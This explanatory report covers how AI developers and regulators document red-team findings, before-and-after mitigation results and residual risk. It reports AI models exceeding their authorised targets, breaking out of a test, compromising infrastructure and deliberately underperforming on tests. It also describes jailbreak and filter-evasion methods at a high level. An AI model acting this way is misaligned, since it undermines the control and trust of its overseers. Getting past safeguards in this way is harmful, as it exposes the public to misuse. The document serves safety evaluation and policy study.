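# Reporting results before and after mitigation, and the remaining risk, after AI red teaming

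## What red-team findings, fixes and remaining risk are

Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system to find out how it fails. Companies that build large AI models do it before release, using their own staff, hired outsiders and other AI models as attackers. They then change the model, or the product around it, in response to what the attackers found. With the release, they publish a system card (also called a model card or model report) that describes the tests, safeguards and risks.

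Readers of such a card will want to know whether the changes worked. To show that they did, a developer has to measure the problem, describe the change, measure again and state what risk remains. A card can easily leave out one of these steps, even though each sounds obvious.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. Its testers ask in various disguised ways how to make a poison at home, and the chatbot gives usable instructions in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%. The company adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests. In the system card, it says only that the issue was "mitigated".

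The reader does not know how often the attacks work now. The company could use the same word whether the rate was zero, 3% or 25%. The reader also does not know whether anyone repeated all 200 attempts. An engineer may have tried only the two worst ones and seen the filter stop them. Even if the testers did repeat all 200, the filter may catch those wordings and miss new ones. It may also block a pharmacist's question about overdoses. And since the card leaves out the original 30% rate, the reader cannot tell whether the company fixed a rare failure or one that happened in nearly a third of attempts.

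The filter could still be excellent. The trouble is that the sentence would read the same either way.

### What a red team produces

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI, that often means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. Sometimes the search turns up a new kind of risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found cases where it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Other testers try to get past existing protections. Those working on the image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that merely look like the forbidden image, got past its defences against sexually explicit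 pictures. OpenAI then reinforced the defences before deployment. The paper's two-sentence account gives no figure for how often the trick worked before or after the fix, so readers can't tell how much the fix helped, much as with the invented card.

A finding is one specific failure that a red team produced, with the attack and the conditions under which it occurred. "The chatbot is unsafe about poisons" is too vague to count. OpenAI usually wants its outside testers to write down the prompt, the answer, the category of the problem, and a risk level with their reasons for choosing it. The conditions matter because a model goes through many versions before release, and testers may be given one with none, some or all of its protections. A 30% failure rate in an early version that no customer will ever use doesn't mean that the product on sale fails 30% of the time.

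Many findings are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so the attacker does not need to find a new one for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says the company aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

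The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result under a stated rule for what counts as success. Without such a rule, testers may disagree about whether an attack succeeded if, for example, the chatbot names the right ingredient but gets the dose wrong. The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the rule. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology on several models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help in 5.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 97.3%. But OpenAI points out that attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier models. The 5.8% figure therefore doesn't show how Sol behaves in ordinary use.

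The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. In another of its tests, OpenAI counts a model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This is stricter than averaging over single attempts, and closer to what a determined attacker would do. An attack that works 30% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time.

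### Kinds of mitigation, and what they cost

A mitigation is any change meant to reduce a risk. The most direct kind is further training, which alters the model itself. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks and train the model to handle them. Red-team findings supply the specific failures they need to train against. Bengio and colleagues consider the method effective but compare the result to a game of cat and mouse, because attackers keep finding new attacks.

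A classifier, such as the filter in the invented example, is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. OpenAI uses two stages for biology and cybersecurity. Fast classifiers detect whether a message touches the subject, and a slower model assesses whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. A company can add a classifier without retraining the main model, and can also switch one off for testing.

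Access limits restrict who can use a capability. OpenAI gives vetted life-sciences organisations some answers about risky biology that it withholds from the general public. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use and can lead to a suspended or banned account. Because monitoring may take effect only after the system has given a harmful answer, a test that scores single answers can miss its effect entirely.

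Safeguards also block some harmless requests, and these errors are called false positives. An attack success rate means little without some count of false positives, because a filter that blocked everything would bring the rate to zero. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses a benchmark called BioTIER to test both for false positives and for harmful requests that get through. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the benchmark as 542 prompts that specialists wrote and sorted into three tiers, from topics that developers should restrict to biology that everyone should be able to ask about.

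OpenAI reports that, on BioTIER, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol, so false positives rose from about 1% to nearly 5%. Readers would have missed that increase if OpenAI had reported only the first two figures. Refusing more hazardous requests doesn't always increase false positives. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals of hazardous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a new layer of blocking, with no effect on the harmless prompts.

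### Safeguard comparisons and fix comparisons

A safeguard comparison runs the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards. It gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and of how much the safeguards prevent. For the tests without safeguards, developers often use a helpful-only model, which they have trained or altered not to refuse requests. A fix comparison is narrower and tests one finding before and after the change that the developer made in response.

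The standard terms make these easy to confuse. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, use "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" for the two sides of a safeguard comparison, and argue that reporting only one can mislead. The terms suggest that the unprotected model came first, but it may not have. Bowen and colleagues note that a developer may train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so that no earlier, unprotected version exists and someone has to make one for the test. The "pre-mitigation" model can therefore be newer than the "post-mitigation" one.

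SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes both comparisons on a single test. In the test, SecureBio asks an AI agent to get round the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, and the safe response is to refuse. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026. With the biological classifiers switched off, the model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant and SecureBio ran the test again.

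| Configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The two middle rows compare results before and after the fix. The top and bottom rows show the effect of the safeguards, and they would have been the same if OpenAI had fixed nothing, because the full production system refused every request throughout. A reader who saw only those two numbers would have correctly concluded that the whole system worked on this test, but would not have learned that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. SecureBio considers those refusals worth having because attackers might get past the classifiers, and because a developer can disable classifiers for trusted customers. Where SecureBio gives the rates before and after the fix, it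 does not describe what OpenAI changed.

OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra compares results with and without safeguards, but not before and after a fix. It gives scores for both Astra and a helpful-only version on a test of predicting how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. OpenAI also reports that its search for new attacks found further jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits, "for which we implemented mitigations", but it gives no success rate from before or after those mitigations. It says it continues to test them against new and adapted attacks, which is more than the invented company offered, but doesn't report how those tests are going.

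Comparing a model with its predecessor does not fill this gap either. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of training data and the methods of safety training, among other things. A better score for Astra is still an improvement, but nobody can attribute it to one particular fix.

Some testers report results only with safeguards off. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the models could break into a realistic company network on their own. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test and warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. Testing without safeguards is a fair way to measure capability, but it does not show whether the safeguards work.

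### Who publishes what

The developer writes the system card and chooses what goes into it. The public text may be a shortened version of an internal document. For example, OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the company's decision to release and contains details that could help attackers. A number missing from a card may still have been measured, but outsiders cannot check it.

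Developers also write risk reports, but in these they use the evidence to judge how dangerous a model is. Their safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage severe risks, encourage such judgements. Bengio and colleagues find that these frameworks commonly require a test of capabilities before mitigation and either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case after it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

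Outside testers sometimes publish under their own names, as SecureBio and AISI did. Their reports can include information that a card leaves out, though the testers usually depend on the developer for access to the relevant model versions. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra but kept control of its methods. It published a summary on December 2, 2026, about two weeks after the model's release.

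Governments can receive confidential reports with details that would be unsafe to publish. Bowen and colleagues want developers to be required to disclose results from before and after mitigation to approved government bodies, and to share their full methods with those bodies when security rules out publication. The public would then have to rely on those bodies to interpret the results well.

Each of these documents describes a system as it was on particular dates. Safeguards can change after launch without a new card, which is why SecureBio now runs BioTIER at regular intervals. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, so a false-positive figure from October would have been out of date.

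### The four parts of a complete account

A complete account of a finding includes the result before the fix, the fix, the result after it and the remaining risk. Both results have to come from the same test with the same rule for success, or a change in the test could explain the difference between them. The description of the fix has to be specific enough for readers to guess where it might fail. For example, if readers know that a filter checks only requests, they can guess that it will miss a harmless-looking request that gets a dangerous answer.

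Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the remaining attack success rate is only part of it. A 3% rate might be tolerable for insults but not for nerve agents. Residual risk also depends on what an attacker would need. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. Stating that hypothesis lets readers assess the judgement, even if they doubt it.

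For the invented chatbot, the company could replace "mitigated" with the following entry. Before the fix, testers obtained usable instructions in 60 of 200 attempts. The company added a filter, a classifier that reads each request, and left the model unchanged. When testers repeated the same 200 attempts, 6 succeeded, or 3%. In an adaptive retest, attackers who knew about the filter made 200 new attempts to get around it, and 16 succeeded, or 8%. The filter also blocked 20 of 1,000 harmless questions about medicines. A patient attacker can still get an answer, most easily by splitting the question over several messages, and the fix gives no protection when business customers use the model without the filter. The company has decided to release the chatbot to the public despite these risks, but to withhold the unfiltered version until it has retrained the model.

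## What guidance documents ask developers to show

Governments and researchers have written many documents on how developers should test AI models and manage their risks. Under most of them, the invented company could publish the word "mitigated" and stop there, partly because the documents make different demands that are easy to confuse. Some call for a developer to fix the problem, some to test the fix, and a few to show the test to somebody else. The company met the demand for a fix by installing its filter. Testing the fix required repeating the 200 attempts, and showing the test required handing over the results from before and after the fix.

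The European Union's code of practice specifies in detail the test results it demands, but the full results go to a regulator. A US government draft recommends publishing results but does not require it. Neither document clearly calls for developers to run the same attack before and after a fix and publish both figures.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act legally binds companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm, such as threats to public health or security. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives companies one way to meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk.

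CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The relevant rules in the Act have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. A company that follows the Code can still breach the Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

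Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a company that has signed the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 lists what the report must contain, including a comparison of each systemic risk "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited".

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test doesn't underestimate what the model can do. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques. Testers might give the model more computing time, better tools or further training, or reword their prompts. They have to guard against trying too little and against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At a minimum, they have to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and give the model the kind of tools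 it would have in real use.

In the invented example, the 30% rate measured how often disguised requests got past the chatbot's refusals. Full elicitation would instead measure how good the chatbot's poison instructions would be if somebody trained the refusals away, connected it to a search engine and let it work for an hour. That result belongs in a safeguard comparison rather than a fix comparison.

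#### How the wording changed

The Code's second draft called more plainly for companies to compare each risk "with and without" mitigations. It also proposed tracking the share of identified risks for which a company had done this, with a target of 100%. The final text does not include this target.

The new wording has advantages. A model without safeguards can look harmless if testers prompt it poorly, so requiring developers to switch the safeguards off would not by itself give a sound baseline. Some mitigations also can't be switched off. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from the training data, it would have to train another model to get a version without that mitigation, which could be very expensive.

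The second draft listed disabling safeguards and using helpful-only models among the ways to elicit a model's capabilities, but Appendix 3.2 of the final Code does not. A company could therefore try hard to elicit its model's capabilities with the classifiers still running, and argue that it had fully elicited them. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, because signatories are to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, and another appendix gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Compliance would still have been easier to check if Appendix 3.2 had required elicitation "without mitigations".

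#### Limitations, retests and the case for release

Measure 7.3 also requires a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations. The invented company would have to report that its filter reads each request separately and so misses a question split over several messages. It would also have to supply all evaluation results relevant to the risk, explain how testers scored them, and compare scores across model versions and test settings. Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These would help officials judge whether the testers had set a sensible threshold for "usable instructions".

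The Code also requires a form of retest. Under Measure 4.2, a company that decides a systemic risk is unacceptable must add mitigations, then identify and analyse the risks again before it proceeds. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of how well the mitigations work, including when attackers try to defeat them. Together with the duty to compare scores across versions, these clauses could give the AI Office something close to a comparison of results before and after a fix.

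The guidance doesn't guarantee another round of testing after a fix, because that depends on the company's judgement of the overall risk. If a red team finds a single jailbreak and the company thinks the total risk is acceptable anyway, it can patch the jailbreak without starting another round. The depth of testing under Appendix 3.3 also depends on how much the case for release relies on a particular mitigation, so a company could reasonably spend months testing its main classifier and very little time testing a small patch.

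Under Measure 7.2, the company has to justify in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the invented chatbot, these might include somebody publishing an easy way to split the poison question over several messages, or business customers starting to use the model without the filter. If such a condition occurs, the company has to update its report. I think this is one of the most useful clauses in the Code because it makes companies replace a vague statement about remaining risk with one that later events can prove wrong.

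The AI Office gets all of this without redactions, except those required by national security laws, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the results and mitigations, but it doesn't have to include the figures. The invented company could therefore give the AI Office every number and tell the public only that it had tested for help with poisons, added a filter and judged the risk acceptable.

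### The US draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers many of the same topics for deliberate misuse. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The document, also called NIST AI 800-1, is the second public draft of a voluntary guide. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 15, 2025.

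For each practice, the draft recommends ways to carry it out and lists records that could show a developer had done so. Practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, says developers should consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. The first two tests would allow a comparison of results with and without safeguards. The third is a useful addition because a product can add protections to a model or weaken the ones it has.

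Under the same practice, a red team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker could. If the team has less time or money than an attacker would, the developer should consider making its task easier, for example by dividing a complex task into pieces. The records should cover the team's expertise, access, resources and time, as well as how far it succeeded. Readers need these details to interpret a good result after a fix, since finding no successful attacks is much weaker evidence when two generalists tried for an afternoon than when ten specialists tried for a month.

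Practice 5.2 describes a process much like a fix comparison. A developer assesses the "residual risk" with its safeguards in place. If it added safeguards in response to a risk it identified, it should "consider re-assessing misuse risk prior to deployment" by red-teaming the model again with those safeguards on.

The recommendation is weak partly because the word "consider" leaves the decision to the developer. It also doesn't specify that the new round should include the original attacks or use the original rule for success. In the invented example, the second team might spend all its time on new attacks and never find out whether the original 60 successful attacks still worked.

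Practice 5.3 lists options for when too much risk remains, including adding safeguards, taking more time to estimate the risk, and releasing the model to fewer people. Developers should also consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the release. The margin should be larger when the risk is more severe or uncertain.

#### What the draft would make public

Practice 7.1 recommends regular transparency reports that include the methods and results of "pre- and post-deployment evaluations of model capabilities, risks, and mitigations". By recommending that developers show tests of mitigations to the public, it goes further than the public part of the EU Code.

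But "pre- and post-deployment" is easy to misread as "pre- and post-mitigation", the terms Bowen and colleagues use when comparing results before and after a safeguard is added. Deployment is when people start using the model. A company could test a fully protected model the day before its release and again a month later, then publish both results as pre- and post-deployment evaluations. Neither result would show how the model behaved without its safeguards or before a particular fix.

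The draft asks developers to describe their safeguards without making them ineffective, and their evaluations without endangering the public. These are good reasons to withhold the text of a working jailbreak, but weaker reasons to withhold a success rate. Someone who knows that a filter cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 3% still doesn't know how to carry out the attack, although a patient attacker would learn that it may be worth trying again.

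### Other guidance from US agencies

NIST's older *AI Risk Management Framework*, from January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind. One of its outcomes, MANAGE 1.4, is that an organisation documents "negative residual risks", which NIST defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The record should cover risks to both those who acquire an AI system from the developer and its end users. This matters when a model is supplied without its protections. The invented company's business customers, for example, would need to know that the version they had bought lacked the filter.

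MANAGE 1.4 calls for a statement of remaining risk but does not specify a test to support it. NIST's companion document for generative AI, AI 600-1 of July 2024, comes closer by suggesting, among other things, that organisations monitor whether risk controls work, with red teaming as one method. An organisation could do this monitoring entirely for its own records.

Newer guidance covers a different kind of failure, in which AI agents exceed what their operators have authorised. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for these advanced systems. It defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's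 controls. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions, so it would not cover most of the jailbreaks that red teams report.

The practices run from collecting evidence, through stopping the unwanted activity, to "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", and then to notifying the government and sharing information with the public. An organisation that followed this order would check its fix before switching the agents back on. The agencies also want developers to test and red-team their controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. They warn against using AI systems as the red team where a stray action could harm critical systems.

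### Executive orders and state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. The companies were also to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". Few later documents connect mitigations with the tests that prompted them in this way. The order did not separately ask for the results of a repeat test. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

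Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which national security agencies assess the cyber capabilities of new models with a classified benchmark. If a model meets the threshold, the agencies ask its developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. The benchmark measures capability, not safeguards, so it can't show whether a fix worked.

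California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been binding law since January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they apply mitigations, review whether those mitigations are adequate before a release, and use outside parties to assess them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

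The law requires developers to disclose some information publicly, but not to compare results from before and after mitigation. A developer can summarise the finished model's risk and omit the results from before its safeguards or fixes. It can also redact information, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that wrote "mitigated" after its own retest showed the fix had failed would be taking a legal risk. That risk might be lower if it had never run a retest, which could give developers a reason not to run one.

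New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Before those changes, the bill would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which would have helped anyone trying to repeat a test after a fix.

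### International and voluntary standards

In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should mitigate the risks that their testing identifies and publish transparency reports that include red-team results. Since February 2025, companies have also been able to answer an OECD questionnaire on how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, but the questions are about general practices, so a company can describe a thorough red-teaming programme without giving figures from before and after mitigation for any model.

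In its 2024 red-teaming guide, Japan's AI Safety Institute calls for the organisation to draw up and carry out an improvement plan after the red team delivers its report, and to follow up after the improvements. This makes someone responsible for a finding after the testers have left, though the follow-up is internal rather than public.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, introduced a 2025 paper on protections against misuse. The paper asks developers to state what their safeguards need to achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further assessment after release, and justify their conclusion. Stating the requirement first is valuable. If the invented company had decided in advance that no more than 1% of attempts should succeed, it could not have presented 3% as a good result. But a developer can do all this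 for its current safeguards without reporting how the model behaved before a fix.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, asks developers to describe their tests in detail but does not ask them to fix anything. It covers evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in system cards, and researchers have since used it to grade published cards. Its criteria cover why a test is relevant to a threat, how testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and any comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. STREAM also asks developers to state which version they tested, how it relates to the one they released, which safeguards were active during the test, and how testers got around them.

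Those details would make a "before" result much easier to interpret. However, STREAM does not cover evidence that a mitigation worked, so a card could meet its criteria without any test of the finished safeguards.

#### A minimum level of protection

None of these documents specifies how good a result has to be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Two developers could therefore both call their safeguards adequate and mean very different things.

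*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The standard covers cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties, and a set of widely accessible jailbreak techniques that attackers can combine. Under it, developers should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, such that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance", meaning usable help.

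*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls this a shared floor, built from defences that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues caution that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out some attacks and some kinds of harm. In particular, Version 1.0 excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses through repeated attempts. A model that fails lacks protections that its developer could have copied from competitors. Two of the four main models failed in the July 2026 tests.

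The standard requires an outcome, not evidence from the developer. FAR.AI can test a public model without knowing what the developer changed or when. It therefore does not have to rely on the developer's account, but the result cannot show whether a particular fix worked. The result also depends on the threshold. In their tests, Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. A fix that cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 60% would remove it from that count, even though the attack would still work more often than not.

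### The documents side by side

The table compares the documents with the most specific requests. "Not specified" means that a document does not specifically request a step, though it may encourage it in general terms.

| Document | Result before | Description of the fix | Retest | Remaining risk | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Yes, as the risk with the model fully elicited | Yes, with its limitations | Yes, if the developer found the risk unacceptable | Yes, with a justification | Summary where necessary; full report to the AI Office | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
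| U.S. AI Safety Institute, AI 800-1 | Suggested, with safeguards off | Yes, a list of safeguards | Suggested | Yes | Yes | Voluntary draft |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | Not specified | Yes, as a response to risk | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, red-team results | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | No, reports to government | Revoked |
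| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments | General approach | General approach to checking mitigations | Not specified | Yes, with redactions | Binding |
| G7 code of conduct | Yes, red-team results | Not specified | Not specified | General assessment of risks | Yes | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | No | No | No | Yes | Voluntary |
| Timm and colleagues, Minimal Standard | No | No | Outside test of the current model | No | FAR.AI publishes its results | No legal force |

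Only the EU Code and AI 800-1 ask developers to fix problems, test the mitigations and show the results. Companies that sign the Code "will provide" the information to the AI Office, whereas AI 800-1 recommends that developers "share" it with the public. SB 53 is the only law in the table that requires publication, but it requires a summary of the risk assessment, not evidence about each fix. STREAM would make the published tests much clearer if the developer had run the right ones.

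A developer that wants to show its fixes worked can combine guidance from several of these documents. It can run a new round of red teaming after adding a safeguard, as in AI 800-1. It can also report sample outputs, limitations and the conditions under which the case for release would fail, as in the EU Code, and state clearly which version the testers used, as in STREAM. The developer still has to make sure that the results from before and after the fix come from the same test.

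## Choosing the "before" measurement

A developer can make the same fix look impressive or trivial by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose the invented chatbot company ran its 200 attempts on several versions of the system and got these results.

| System tested | Successful attempts | Drop once the filter is on |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of the model | 196 (98%) | 95 points |
| Current model, filter switched off | 60 (30%) | 27 points |
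| System just before the fix | 60 (30%) | 27 points |
| Previous release of the chatbot | 16 (8%) | 5 points |
| Finished product, filter on | 6 (3%) | |

Every figure is accurate, but the filter caused only the drop from 30% to 3%. A comparison with the helpful-only version also attributes to the filter the effect of refusals that the model had already learned. A comparison with the previous release hides most of the filter's effect, because the new model was much worse than the old one until the company added the filter.

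The two 30% rows match because the company changed only the filter, so switching it off recreates the earlier system. Most real products already have classifiers when a finding comes in, and switching them all off would remove the older protections along with the new one. Retraining can't be switched off, so if that is the fix, the developer needs a copy of the earlier model, with the same settings and tools, saved before work on the fix starts. If the developer retrains the model on forty findings at once, the comparison measures the combined effect of all forty.

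### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model gives an idea of what is at stake if the safeguards fail. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such a model "railfree", meaning that its system-level guardrails are off and it doesn't show learned refusals. The safeguarded release candidate refused outright when asked to get round DNA manufacturers' screening. The railfree version usually found a known method that beat one commercial screening system, though SecureBio thinks a criminal would find the method inconvenient. SecureBio could not have known from the refusal alone whether the model was able to do the task.

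Training a model not to refuse can change it in other ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, while its helpful-only version scored 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better on predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, with 0.45 against 0.42. For the protein test, OpenAI's table uses the higher score, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model could do at its best.

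*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, found larger problems. A helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. When researchers gave a helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 a goal that a high score on an arithmetic test would interfere with, it was much more likely than the ordinary version to do badly on purpose. Either behaviour would make the model look less capable in the baseline than it is. Developers can check for both. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that Anthropic did so in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from that model's dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version.

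Helpful-only models are a poor baseline for findings about a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives its users. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, apparently because of the helpful-only training. A developer that compared that model with its finished product could credit its safeguards with preventing bad behaviour that the helpful-only training had introduced.

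### The same model with classifiers off

Testers can switch off the classifiers and leave the trained refusals in place to see how much protection the model itself provides. This takes little effort, and it tests the model customers will use rather than a version made specially for testing. It is a bad way to measure ability, though, because the model gets no credit for questions it refuses.

Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a large difference to the score. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and the experts' consensus answers score 80%. Astra scored 63% (38 correct answers), or 90% (54 correct answers) when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. A reader who saw only the first score would think that Astra was well below the experts.

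The 90% figure is an upper bound because OpenAI assumes that Astra would have answered every refused question correctly. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, on OpenAI's figures, assuming the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a developer that used one before a fix and the other afterwards would report different scores even if the fix had changed nothing.

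Developers can also take the "before" measurement with a single safeguard switched off. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) compares how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests with and without a refusal policy in its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Grok 4 refused far more requests with the policy. The model was otherwise the same, so the comparison gives a good idea of what that safeguard added.

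### Why the previous release is a poor baseline

System cards often compare a new model with the one before it. After its models broke out of a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. This helps customers choose between the two models. But OpenAI changed much else between Sol and Astra, so the result can't isolate the effect of any particular fix.

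Test conditions also matter. The 48% figure is for Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar evaluation in which a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. If a developer tested an old model without that setup and a new one with it, the new one could look far safer even if its training had not made it any safer.

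The choice of questions can also favour the newer model, as with the jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier releases. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models were handling badly. If two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a developer builds a test entirely from the older model's failures, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%.

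Even the old model's score may change. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable because the graders and datasets change. Refusals can also distort the comparison. Some of Astra's adjusted biology scores were much higher than its predecessors'. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to safety training, because Astra refused more questions and each refusal counted as a success. A developer could mistake the higher scores for a large gain in dangerous knowledge.

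### The argument for reporting both measurements

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI made the best-known case for reporting results with and without safeguards. Their argument explains why a low attack success rate is not enough to judge a release. It doesn't settle how to test an individual fix, because it is about safeguard comparisons.

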